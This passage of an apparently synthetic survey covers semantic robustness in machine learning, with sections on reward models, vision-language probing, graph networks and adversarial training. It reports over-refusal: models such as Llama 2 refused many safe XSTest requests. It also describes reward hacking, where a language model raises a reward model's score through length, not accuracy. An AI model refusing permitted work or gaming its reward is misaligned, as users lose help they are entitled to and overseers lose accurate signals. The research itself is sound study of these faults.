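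Adding altered questions, labelled "no answer", to the training data reduced the success rate of the name-swapping attack from 54.7% to 18.9%. The overall score stayed at 76.5, but the score on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2, while the score on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0 to 80.7. The model had become better at declining to answer, but this made it somewhat worse on questions it should have answered.

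The same training also helped against Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, raising the score on one of their test sets from 66.0 to 70.3. Jia and Liang had blamed the sensitivity errors these sentences cause on too much invariance. The improvement supports that diagnosis and shows that making a model more responsive to meaning can reduce both kinds of error.

When a change of meaning leads a model to a wrong answer, the model may have been confused by the change or may have ignored it. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) separated these cases by looking at passages where models answered correctly on both the original and a control version. When the models got the altered version wrong, they repeated their original answer 82% of the time.

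### Separate scores for captions and instructions

A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish the two faults, so newer tests score them separately. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) tested nine models that measure how well a caption fits an image. The test used 40,000 photographs, each with five human-written captions. A program paraphrased the captions, for example by adding "a photo of", and made false versions by changing an object, a colour or a number.

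Write s for the model's score for a caption with its image. Lee then defines

invariance error = average of |s(caption) − s(paraphrase)|

sensitivity gap = average of [s(caption) − s(false caption)].

The invariance error should be small and the gap large. A third measure, the positive rate, is the share of false captions that score lower than the original. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
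|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 87.3% |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |
| SigLIP base, smaller images | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |

A model that gave every caption the same score would have a perfect invariance error of zero, but its gap would also be zero. None of the nine models failed in this way. The SigLIP models both reacted more to paraphrases and reacted less reliably to false captions, so there was no trade-off between these models.

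Lee attributes SigLIP's results to its training, which scores each image-caption pair independently instead of ranking captions against one another. A fault in the test could also explain them, because SigLIP did no better than chance when the false caption named a different object, even though it classifies objects well in standard tests. The evidence that the better models are weak with numbers is more convincing. The smallest CLIP model preferred the original caption 95% of the time when an object had changed but only 66% of the time when a number had.

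Robots that follow written instructions show why the separate scores matter. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In simulation, it turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". On tasks from its fine-tuning data, convoluted rewordings cut its success from 97% to 47%. On other tasks, they made no measurable difference: success was 52% before and 48% after.

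Watts and Cui suggest that the model pays attention to language only where training has taught it to. A test that only reworded instructions would therefore make it seem more robust on the unfamiliar tasks. They cite an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, in which neither paraphrased nor nonsensical instructions affected a robot's success, because the robot ignored the text, as the constant classifier ignores its input, and repeated a memorised movement.

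### Teaching reward models what to ignore

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour those with higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. If people tended to prefer longer answers, it may learn to reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by writing more without being more accurate. Such a reward model is too sensitive to length and may be too invariant to factual errors.

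Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, address both faults with a method called Crome:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, with as few other changes as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as tied. Neither answer is now relevant, so differences in length or style should not affect the scores.
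4. The reward model trains on the original pairs and on those new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus that of the second, and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) the predicted probability that the first is better. The losses are

first answer preferred: −log σ(Δ)

tied: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The paper prints the second term with an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences between tied answers. Without it, both losses are 0.69 at Δ = 0. At Δ = 2, the first falls to 0.13 and the second rises to 1.13, so the same difference in scores is rewarded for the first kind of pair and penalized for tied answers.

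RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table compares Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method for making reward models more robust. All three reward models start from the language model Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly.

| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
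| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |

Across three base models and two ways of scoring, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. But when the Gemma-2-9B model scored each answer separately, Crome was 3.3 points worse than RRM in the difficult chat category.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, repeats these comparisons after edits that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Much of Crome's advantage on the edited answers therefore comes from being more accurate in general, and only a little from being less affected by the edits.

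Every version with the tied pairs beat the version without them on both benchmarks. Srivastava and colleagues also tried pairing an answer with its paraphrase as a tie, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. When it does, the tie label would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality, just as adversarial training can teach a digit classifier to ignore a new stroke.

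Crome uses a language model in place of the oracle to list the qualities and rewrite the answers, so it avoids this mistake only as far as that model is reliable. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, the average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, which was still higher than RRM's.

### Harmless requests and their harmful twins

Safety training gives language models a similar problem, because a harmless request and a harmful one can differ by a word or two. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them as little as possible. One safe request is about how to "kill a Python process", meaning to stop a computer program, and the unsafe version replaces the process with a person. The test needs both lists because a model could get a perfect score on the safe requests by answering everything, or on the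 unsafe ones by refusing everything.

Among the 2023 models, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of the safe requests. A Mistral model refused only 1.6%, but complied with very dangerous requests. GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the safe requests and all but one of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to models' oversensitivity to certain words. When each request is compared with its twin, however, these refusals are invariance errors, because the model responds the same way to both requests when the correct responses differ. A model makes this error if it refuses a harmful request and still refuses after an edit makes it harmless, or if it complies with both versions. A test for oversensitivity would instead reword a request without changing what it asks for.

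*PsychoSafe* (2026) shows that a low refusal rate on safe requests can be misleading on its own. After fine-tuning to give psychologically informed refusals, a version of the model Qwen3.5-27B refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe requests, or 9 in total. But it refused just 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59% before fine-tuning, and failed to refuse the other 166. Even if all nine refused safe requests were twins of those 166, the model refused neither request in at least 157 cases, or 78% of the unsafe list.

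Recent work on separate safety filters also uses pairs. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) matches 4,875 medical requests that break a policy with acceptable ones on the same topic. In one set of 1,800 pairs, the two groups average 123.5 and 123.8 characters, so a filter cannot tell them apart by length. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs each category of harmful request with realistic legitimate ones, such as questions from journalists or doctors. These requests are less closely matched but more like what users would ask.

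Counting both errors also makes it possible to tell a better judgement from a greater willingness to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did this for 13 models. Let H be the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

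discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the model separates the two kinds of request better, while a lower c means it refuses more of both.

They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusing prompts. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving d′.

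The models themselves differed much more, with d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88, but cost limited the tests of these two and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 28–30 requests each, too few for a reliable ranking. The ten open-weight models were tested on 850 requests, but 400 of the harmful ones came from a benchmark without harmless counterparts.

These scores treat every response as either a refusal or not. If a model withholds the dangerous part of an answer but offers safe help, Gupta and Tanwisuth's calculation counts this as a failure to refuse. Yet this may be the best response, and OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) trains models to give it by evaluating whether the output is safe rather than whether the model refused. In controlled experiments, the method made responses safer than refusal training did when a request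 could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, while safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests stayed about the same. The comparison with digits is weakest for ambiguous requests, because a person can usually tell whether an altered 4 has become a 9, but the wording of a request may not reveal what the user intends.

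## Measuring both errors when the correct label is known

In an artificial task with known probabilities, a program can compute the best possible answer for every altered input. Researchers can then count both kinds of error without human judges, and prove that a classifier can avoid both.

### A reference classifier in place of the oracle

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a second classifier, g, to decide whether a change matters. For images, g would be human vision. A change δ of size at most ε is adversarial for a classifier f only if

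f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

These are the conditions for a sensitivity adversarial example whose correct label has to stay the same, with g in place of the oracle.

Their main theorem assumes that g is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it gives each input its most likely label, so that no classifier is more accurate. Consider the classifier that minimises

ordinary error + λ × adversarial error,

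where the adversarial error is the share of inputs for which an adversarial change exists. If the search covers all possible classifiers, the result is Bayes-optimal for every λ of zero or more. The reason is simple. The reference has the lowest possible ordinary error, and its adversarial error is zero because it cannot disagree with itself. Any less accurate classifier has a higher total. By this definition, robustness costs no accuracy.

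The theorem covers only classifiers that reach the exact minimum. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier whose ordinary error is within two percentage points of the best possible. Small changes that don't change the reference's label can still fool it on at least 95% of inputs.

### Why a fixed radius still has a trade-off

Papers such as *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) use the usual robust error, which requires the same answer throughout the ball. This is why the conflict they study between robustness and accuracy seems to contradict this theorem.

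An example from Suggala and colleagues shows the difference. Each input is a point in one of two equally likely squares. Its first coordinate lies between −3 and −1 in the left square and between 1 and 3 in the right one. The label is positive 70% of the time in the right square and 30% of the time in the left. The rule "positive if the first coordinate is at least 0" is Bayes-optimal, with an error of 30%.

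Suppose an attacker may move each coordinate by up to 2. Half the points are then close enough to zero to cross it. The usual robust error counts all of these as mistakes, along with 30% of the others:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

A constant classifier has a robust error of only 0.5, so it scores better than the Bayes-optimal rule on the usual measure. If the Bayes-optimal rule defines the correct label, a perturbation that crosses zero changes that label and no longer counts as an attack. The rule's total error is then 0.3, while the constant classifier's is still 0.5.

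Suggala and colleagues prove that the usual measure also has no trade-off if some Bayes-optimal rule almost never changes its label within ε of an input. In the example, this condition holds up to a radius of 1. If no Bayes-optimal rule meets the condition, putting enough weight on robustness always reduces accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different definitions of robustness. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* similarly attributes the trade-off to a robust error that requires the same answer for all nearby inputs.

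Suggala and colleagues did not settle whether real photographs meet the condition at the usual radii. In a later study by Bartoldson and colleagues, a perturbation within 8/255 made an image of a horse look like a dog, which suggests that some CIFAR-10 images do not meet it.

### Graphs with known probabilities

Suggala and colleagues use a definition that covers only excessive sensitivity, so the constant classifier has an adversarial error of zero. Gosch and colleagues added a matching definition for excessive invariance and measured both errors on graphs.

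In a citation network, each node is a paper, its features record the words it contains, and its links are citations. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic by combining the paper's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker tries to change the prediction by adding or removing a few links. Papers in Cora, a standard citation dataset, have only 3.9 links on average, so changing a few links can replace a paper's whole neighbourhood.

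Earlier work tried to keep such attacks inconspicuous by preserving how many nodes have each number of links, but this does not preserve meaning. An attacker can remove one link between two nodes of class A and another between two nodes of class B, then link each A node to a different one of the B nodes. Every node still has the same number of links, but each of these four has swapped a neighbour in its own class for one in the other.

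Gosch and colleagues instead generated graphs of 1,000 nodes from a contextual stochastic block model, which adds each node in three steps:

1. Choose its class, A or B, with equal probability.
2. Draw its 21 features from a bell curve centred on the average for that class. The two averages are K standard deviations apart.
3. Link it to each existing node with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not.

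The link probabilities imitate Cora. K controls how informative the features are. A classifier that uses only features can be at most 50.8% accurate at K = 0.1 and at most 99.3% accurate at K = 5.

Since all the probabilities are known, a program can compute the Bayes-optimal label. It starts with the evidence from the features, adds log(0.63/0.15) ≈ 1.44 for each neighbour in class A and subtracts 1.44 for each neighbour in class B. A positive total means that A is more likely. If the features are uninformative and the classes are equally large, the calculation gives:

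| Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Total | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.87 | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.44 | 81% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | −1.44 | 19% |

If a node starts with three neighbours in class A and one in class B, adding three links to nodes in class B therefore changes its most likely class.

Such changes are common within the limits that researchers use. At K = 1, linking a test node to one node of the other class changed the reference's label for 9% of test nodes, and linking it to three changed the label for 47%. When the attacker could add two more links than the node already had, the label changed for 99%.

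### One loss for each error

Write G for the original graph and G′ for an altered one that the attacker is allowed to make. The two losses for a node are

adversarial loss = average of [ max over G′ with g(G′) = g(G) of 1{f(G′) ≠ g(G)} − 1{f(G) ≠ g(G)} ]

over-robust loss = average of [ max over G′ with f(G′) = f(G) of 1{g(G′) ≠ f(G)} − 1{g(G) ≠ f(G)} ].

The first loss covers cases where the classifier changes its answer but the reference label stays the same. Swapping f and g gives the second loss, which covers cases where the reference label changes but the classifier's answer does not. The subtracted terms exclude nodes that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

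Gosch and colleagues prove that any classifier that minimises the ordinary error plus a weighted sum of these losses is Bayes-optimal. A classifier can thus have the best possible accuracy and make neither kind of error. The theorem assumes that

- the reference is Bayes-optimal,
- the set of classifiers under consideration includes a Bayes-optimal one, and
- exact ties between classes have probability zero.

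The proof also relies on all Bayes-optimal classifiers agreeing about the altered graphs. They do in this model, because every pattern of links has some chance of occurring. If an attacker could create inputs that never occur in the data, two Bayes-optimal classifiers might disagree about them. The theorem would then hold only if the set of classifiers included the reference itself.

Low values of the two losses do not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that always gives the opposite answer from the reference scores zero on both, because it has no correct answers for an attacker to change.

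The theorem also does not show that a graph neural network can represent the best classifier, or that training would find it. At K = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal classifier was 90.3% accurate, while the study's six kinds of graph network were 70.6% to 77.6% accurate.

### How much robustness was unwanted

To measure excessive invariance, Gosch and colleagues counted how many link changes a classifier withstood at each node, divided by the node's number of links, and averaged the results. They then repeated the count but stopped at the point where the reference's label changed. Over-robustness is the share of the first figure that the second leaves out:

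over-robustness = 1 − (robustness before the correct label changes) / (total robustness).

If a classifier withstands changes to 80% of a node's links on average, but the average is only 56% when we stop counting once the correct label changes, its over-robustness is 1 − 0.56/0.80 = 30%.

The main test used a deliberately weak attack that linked each node to the most similar-looking nodes of the other class. With no limit on the number of added links, all six kinds of graph network still gave the same predictions after the most likely class had changed.

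The researchers also let the attack change up to as many links as the node already had. The highest over-robustness, 43% at K = 0.1, came from a network that uses only a node's own features. Changing links cannot affect this network's predictions, so its over-robustness is the most that this attack can measure. The graph networks were fairly close, at 32.5% to 37.4%.

One reason may be that these networks use the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels, even when the labels are known. Label propagation adds the known labels. Nodes with known labels start with those labels, and the others start with the network's predictions. The method then repeatedly mixes each node's starting scores with its neighbours' current scores. The table shows the effect of label propagation at K = 0.5, under the weak attack and under a stronger one that uses the attacked network's gradient.

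| Classifier | Accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 1.9% |
| GAT | 77.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT with label propagation | 86.7% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| APPNP | 76.7% | 30.1% | 13.1% |
| APPNP with label propagation | 86.3% | 22.0% | 6.6% |

Label propagation reduced over-robustness and made these networks much more accurate, but it could lower accuracy slightly when the features were very informative. At K = 5, for example, GCN's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.7%.

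The figures for the strong attack are lower because it selects links that change the network's prediction quickly. The prediction often changes before the correct label does, which leaves little unwanted robustness to count. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that the networks respond properly to semantic changes. Under the weak attack, the same networks also keep their predictions after the correct label has changed, so they are too sensitive to some links and too invariant to others.

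The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. When the attacker added random links to the other class, label propagation on its own was the least robust method by the usual measure, but it was the most robust at K = 0.5 and below after Gosch and colleagues excluded robustness beyond the semantic change.

### Evidence from real graphs

Nobody knows the probabilities behind a real citation network, so the researchers could not compute over-robustness there. They counted how many links to another class could be added to a node before a GCN's prediction changed. On Cora-ML, a version of the Cora data, the median prediction for a paper with a single link stayed the same after more than ten links were added. In the synthetic graphs, by contrast, when links were informative (K of 3 or less), a node's most likely class changed on average after at most as many link changes as the node had links.

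Label propagation again made the GCN less resistant to added links on all five real datasets, while its accuracy changed by −1.0 to +1.1 percentage points. This fits the synthetic results, but Gosch and colleagues present over-robustness on real graphs only as a conjecture. If a paper's words make its topic obvious, a classifier's prediction should stay the same no matter how many unrelated papers the attacker links to it.

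Even in the synthetic graphs, the "correct" class is the one most likely given the evidence. A node's actual class does not change when an attacker adds links, because the model samples the class before the links. The reference classifier can also be wrong. In *AHSG* (2024), a later study of graph attacks, a similar classifier correctly classified 92.4% of nodes in unaltered graphs.

Whether a classifier should follow the new evidence depends on why the links changed. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over an innocent social-media account and uses it maliciously while trying to stay undetected. The new links then reflect a real change, and a classifier that ignores them misses the takeover. But if an account was malicious all along and befriends ordinary users as a disguise, a good classifier would discount those links, and the measure would count this as over-robustness.

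### Letting the required region follow the data

Other theories avoid the fixed-radius trade-off by ending each protected region where a reference classifier changes its label. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue for a robust loss that adapts to the data in this way. In their earlier version, a classifier must be correct at x and keep the same label throughout the largest ball around x in which a chosen Bayes-optimal classifier's label is constant. The Bayes-optimal classifier always meets the second requirement, so its robust loss equals its ordinary error.

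Chowdhury and Urner also show that, for some data, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs when the fixed radius is slightly too large. This happens even though the classes are fully separate and every label is certain.

The balls around the data points can leave parts of the space uncovered. Suppose the data consist of one point of each class, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the reference labels each point by the sign of its first coordinate. Each ball has radius 1, so (−1, 5) lies outside both balls and a classifier may give any answer there.

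The nearest-point regions of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri have no such gaps, because together they cover every input except those equally close to both classes. A classifier that is correct and constant on each region matches the nearest-point reference on all the inputs they cover, so it makes neither kind of error relative to that reference.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that some existing methods approach this ideal as the data grow. One is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the k training points closest to an input. For n training points, k has to grow faster than log n to approach the ideal, whereas slower growth can be enough for accuracy alone.

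### Inputs that the data never contain

A Bayes-optimal classifier has to give the most likely label to inputs that the data distribution can produce. It can give any label to other inputs without losing accuracy, so the data alone do not determine a reference label for them.

In a simple case from Gourdeau and colleagues, each input is a string of bits, and the first two bits are always equal in the data. The correct label is either the first bit or the second. Both rules fit every possible training example, but they give different labels when an attacker flips one of the two bits. If the true rule is chosen at random, any learner's exact-in-the-ball error is at least 50% on average, however many examples it trains on.

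The same freedom can leave a trained classifier too sensitive. Suggala and colleagues consider data in which many coordinates are always zero. Training never adjusts the weights on these coordinates, so the weights keep their random starting values. The trained classifier is Bayes-optimal, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs by slightly changing these coordinates, as judged by a reference that ignores them. If the reference treated them as meaningful, some of the same changes might alter the correct label.

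When the data distribution doesn't determine an input's label, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the label of the nearest data point, but people may label the input differently. For example, accuracy on MNIST's own distribution places almost no constraint on the labels of the hand-edited digits, although people read most of them as different digits from the originals.

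## Ways to specify which changes should matter

The training data do not determine how a classifier should label the hand-edited digits, so a designer who wants particular labels has to supply more information. Researchers have tried listing harmless transformations, fitting a radius to each image, learning a distance from human judgements, marking label changes with pairs of examples, and asking people about individual images. Each of these methods supplies only part of the information needed. A perfectly aligned distance would be enough, but constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

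### Known symmetries

A designer often knows that some transformation does not matter. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after it moves two pixels to the left. Data augmentation uses this knowledge by adding transformed copies of the training images with their original labels.

In the artificial task with one true feature, augmentation would solve the whole problem, but only if the designer already knows which features are irrelevant. The designer can then give those features random values in every copy, so that they no longer predict the label and a classifier can do well only by using x₁.

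Tramèr and colleagues tried augmentation on MNIST. During training, their attacker rotated and shifted each digit slightly, then changed every pixel by up to ε, for ε from 0 to 0.4. They tested the networks on digits that people read differently after pixel changes of up to 0.4. Networks trained with augmentation agreed with people more often than networks trained without it, but those trained with large ε still agreed less often than an undefended network did.

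Augmentation also made robustness at large radii harder to learn, and robust accuracy fell as ε grew. Tramèr and colleagues expected this, because the combined attack resembles the procedure that produced their altered digits. A network that resisted this attack at a large radius would have to fit labels that people consider wrong. A designer could therefore treat a sharp fall in robust accuracy as a sign that the radius is too large.

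Another way to use a symmetry is to build it into the network. A layer f is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a predictable way:

f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x),

where g is a transformation such as a rotation and ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. Ordinary convolutional layers have this property for shifts, since moving the picture moves the layer's activations by the same amount. Other designs extend it to rotations and changes of scale. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that rotation-equivariant networks are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks, but that most of this research designs a new architecture for each transformation or group of related ones.

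Robustness to rotations can conflict with robustness to small pixel changes. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images rotated by random angles. Widening the range of angles made the networks' predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under ℓ∞ attacks. Increasing the radius used in adversarial training had the opposite effects. The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and included rotation-equivariant networks.

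They also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. One feature matches the label with probability p, and a "rotation" moves the many weaker features round in a circle. If a classifier has accuracy s on rotated inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

1 − s(1 − p)/p.

For s = 99%, the limit is 58% when p = 0.7 and 95% when p = 0.95. The second limit hardly restricts the classifier, so the experiments are better evidence of a serious conflict than the theorem is.

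Networks trained for one kind of robustness and then the other lost the first while learning the second. Kamath and colleagues got a better balance by attacking randomly transformed images and gradually making both the transformations and the attacks harder.

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers made CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks more robust to gradient attacks, without adversarial training. This is compatible with the earlier trade-off, because they compared different architectures, whereas Kamath and colleagues varied the range of rotations in training. Wang and colleagues also prove that an equivariant network's scores are equally steep at an image and at its rotated copies. This implies that the copies are as robust as the original, but not that either is more robust than it would be in an ordinary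 network.

A more basic limitation of symmetries is that they specify only changes that should not affect the answer, so a classifier that gives every input the same answer respects all of them. For example, a list of rotations and shifts does not include the information that an extra stroke can turn one digit into another.

### A radius fitted to each image

A designer can let the training procedure set how much change each image should withstand, instead of listing transformations. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, motivate this with a CIFAR-10 image of a bird that has possible images of deer within 8/255 of it. These deer images are not in the training set, so the example does not contradict the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured between dataset images.

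Nobody knows in advance how far each image is from another class, so the method adjusts a stored radius for each image during training:

1. Attack the image at its stored radius plus a small step γ. If the network still gives the original label, choose this larger radius.
2. If the attack succeeds, try again at the stored radius. If the network now gives the original label, keep that radius.
3. If this attack succeeds too, choose the stored radius minus γ.
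4. Move the stored radius a fraction β of the way towards the chosen one, then train on the image attacked at the new radius.

Suppose the stored radius is 8/255, γ is 2/255 and β is 0.1. If the network withstands the attack at 10/255, the new radius is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10)/255 = 8.2/255. If it fails at both 10/255 and 8/255, the new radius is 7.8/255.

Training usually starts with about ten passes through the data at a fixed radius, because an untrained network would fail almost every attack and the radii would quickly shrink. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on the unaltered version.

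On CIFAR-10, the method raised a large network's ordinary accuracy from 86.9% to 91.3% and its accuracy under a 1,000-step attack at 8/255 from 44.8% to 46.5%. However, the network's accuracy on attacks designed for a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. The ImageNet results show a clearer trade-off between small and large changes. In those tests, the attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class.

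| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Fitted radii | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

The lower accuracy at 16/255 may be partly desirable, if the network now responds to changes that alter the object. The scores cannot show whether this has happened, because they count every switch to the attacker's class as an error.

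Balaji and colleagues found that many images with small radii looked ambiguous and seemed to change class at 16/255, while images with large radii did not. This suggests that the fitted radii partly follow human judgement. But the radii are fitted without consulting people, based on where the network's prediction changes, which may be far from where the correct label changes.

In the earlier two-number task, the correct answer depends on whether the first number is above 0. Suppose the network instead answers "positive" whenever the second number is below 1. At (0.2, 0), no attack smaller than 1 can change its answer, so the fitted radius grows to about 1, even though the correct label changes at a distance of 0.2. Training then labels points well inside the negative region "positive", which reinforces the network's mistake. If a network is too sensitive, its radii instead shrink around the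 images that most need protection.

*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that a related method, which sets each radius to the smallest change that fools the network, failed to beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Instead of searching for that change, the paper uses a fixed formula that gives larger radii to images on which the network is already robust, so its radii also depend on the network's behaviour.

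### Learned distances

Training can use human judgements through a learned distance. LPIPS, the distance that Nanda and colleagues used to search for matching codes, passes two images through a neural network and compares the activations at several layers. It then adds up the differences, weighted to fit people's judgements of which images look more alike.

However, a measure of general resemblance is not specific to the task. Adding one short stroke to a digit may leave the image looking much like the original but still change which digit people read.

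Addepalli and colleagues use LPIPS in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, their method for CIFAR-10 changes of up to 16/255, only some of which alter what the image shows. For changes of up to 12/255, they use ordinary adversarial training because they assume people cannot notice changes that small. This assumption does not always hold, since Bartoldson and colleagues later found changes within 8/255 that altered what people saw.

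Beyond 12/255, training alternates between two kinds of sample:

- For a nuisance sample, the attacker looks for a change δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ). Here L is the usual loss and λ sets the penalty for looking different from the original. The network learns to give the altered image the same class probabilities as the original.
- For a semantic sample, the attacker drops the LPIPS penalty and searches within a larger radius for a change δ̂. The method cuts this back to the current radius to get a smaller change δ̃. The network learns to give x + δ̃ a mixture of its own predictions for the original and for the more strongly altered image.

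In symbols, the target for a semantic sample is

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂),

where f gives the probability of each class. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 90% probability of "frog" and 10% of "deer". For the strongly altered version, it gives 20% and 80%. With α = 0.7, the target for the intermediate image is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% "frog" and 31% "deer". Ordinary adversarial training would insist on "frog".

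The full loss is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for missing the target on the altered one. The table compares the method with AWP, the strongest earlier method in the study, with both using the same large architecture.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | AWP | Oracle-aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 | 30.9% | 35.3% |
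| AutoAttack, 16/255 | 23.1% | 26.6% |

The gradient-free attacks matter most at 16/255 because they tend to leave the object recognisable. Addepalli and colleagues also removed parts of the method from a smaller network to see what each contributed.

| Version | No attack | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Random-search attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |
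| No LPIPS penalty | 78.5% | 50.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| No mixed target | 79.3% | 50.6% | 23.7% | 31.2% |
| Neither | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |

Together, the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target raised ordinary accuracy by three percentage points but did not improve robustness at 16/255. Without either of them, the model still scored 32.0% under the random-search attack, compared with 28.5% for AWP on the same architecture. The advantage at 16/255 therefore comes mostly from other parts of the training, such as the gradual increase in radius. The oracle-aligned parts recover ordinary accuracy that would otherwise be lost by training at a large radius.

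The method also relies on two substitutes for human judgement. The first is LPIPS. Its standard version, built on an ordinary network, could not separate nuisance attacks from semantic ones, so Addepalli and colleagues based it on a running average of the network they were training. The second is the network's own prediction, which replaces the oracle in the mixed target. They justify this by noting that attacks on robust networks tend to look like the class the network predicts. But if a new stroke or object does not change the network's prediction, the mixed target trains the network to keep ignoring it.

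Addepalli and colleagues state that an ideal defence would match the oracle's new label after a semantic change. Because labelling altered images is expensive, they dropped this goal from the evaluation and measured only ordinary accuracy and robustness. The results therefore do not show whether the method reduces invariance errors.

Their study also suggests that an image's contrast can help indicate how large a radius it can support. Low-contrast photographs visibly changed class at smaller radii than high-contrast ones, and the method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images. A designer could measure contrast without relying on any network's predictions.

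### Pairs that mark where the label changes

People can also point out a semantic change directly. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 project by Kaushik and colleagues, who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. The original and edited versions have different labels but very similar wording, so a model has to use the edited words to label both correctly.

In the two-number task, suppose a designer supplies (0.2, 0) and (−0.1, 0) as a pair with different labels, and (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 5) as a pair with the same label. The rule "positive whenever the second number is below 1" fails on both pairs. The correct rule passes, but so does any rule that uses only the first number and switches between −0.1 and 0.2. A closer pair with different labels would narrow that range.

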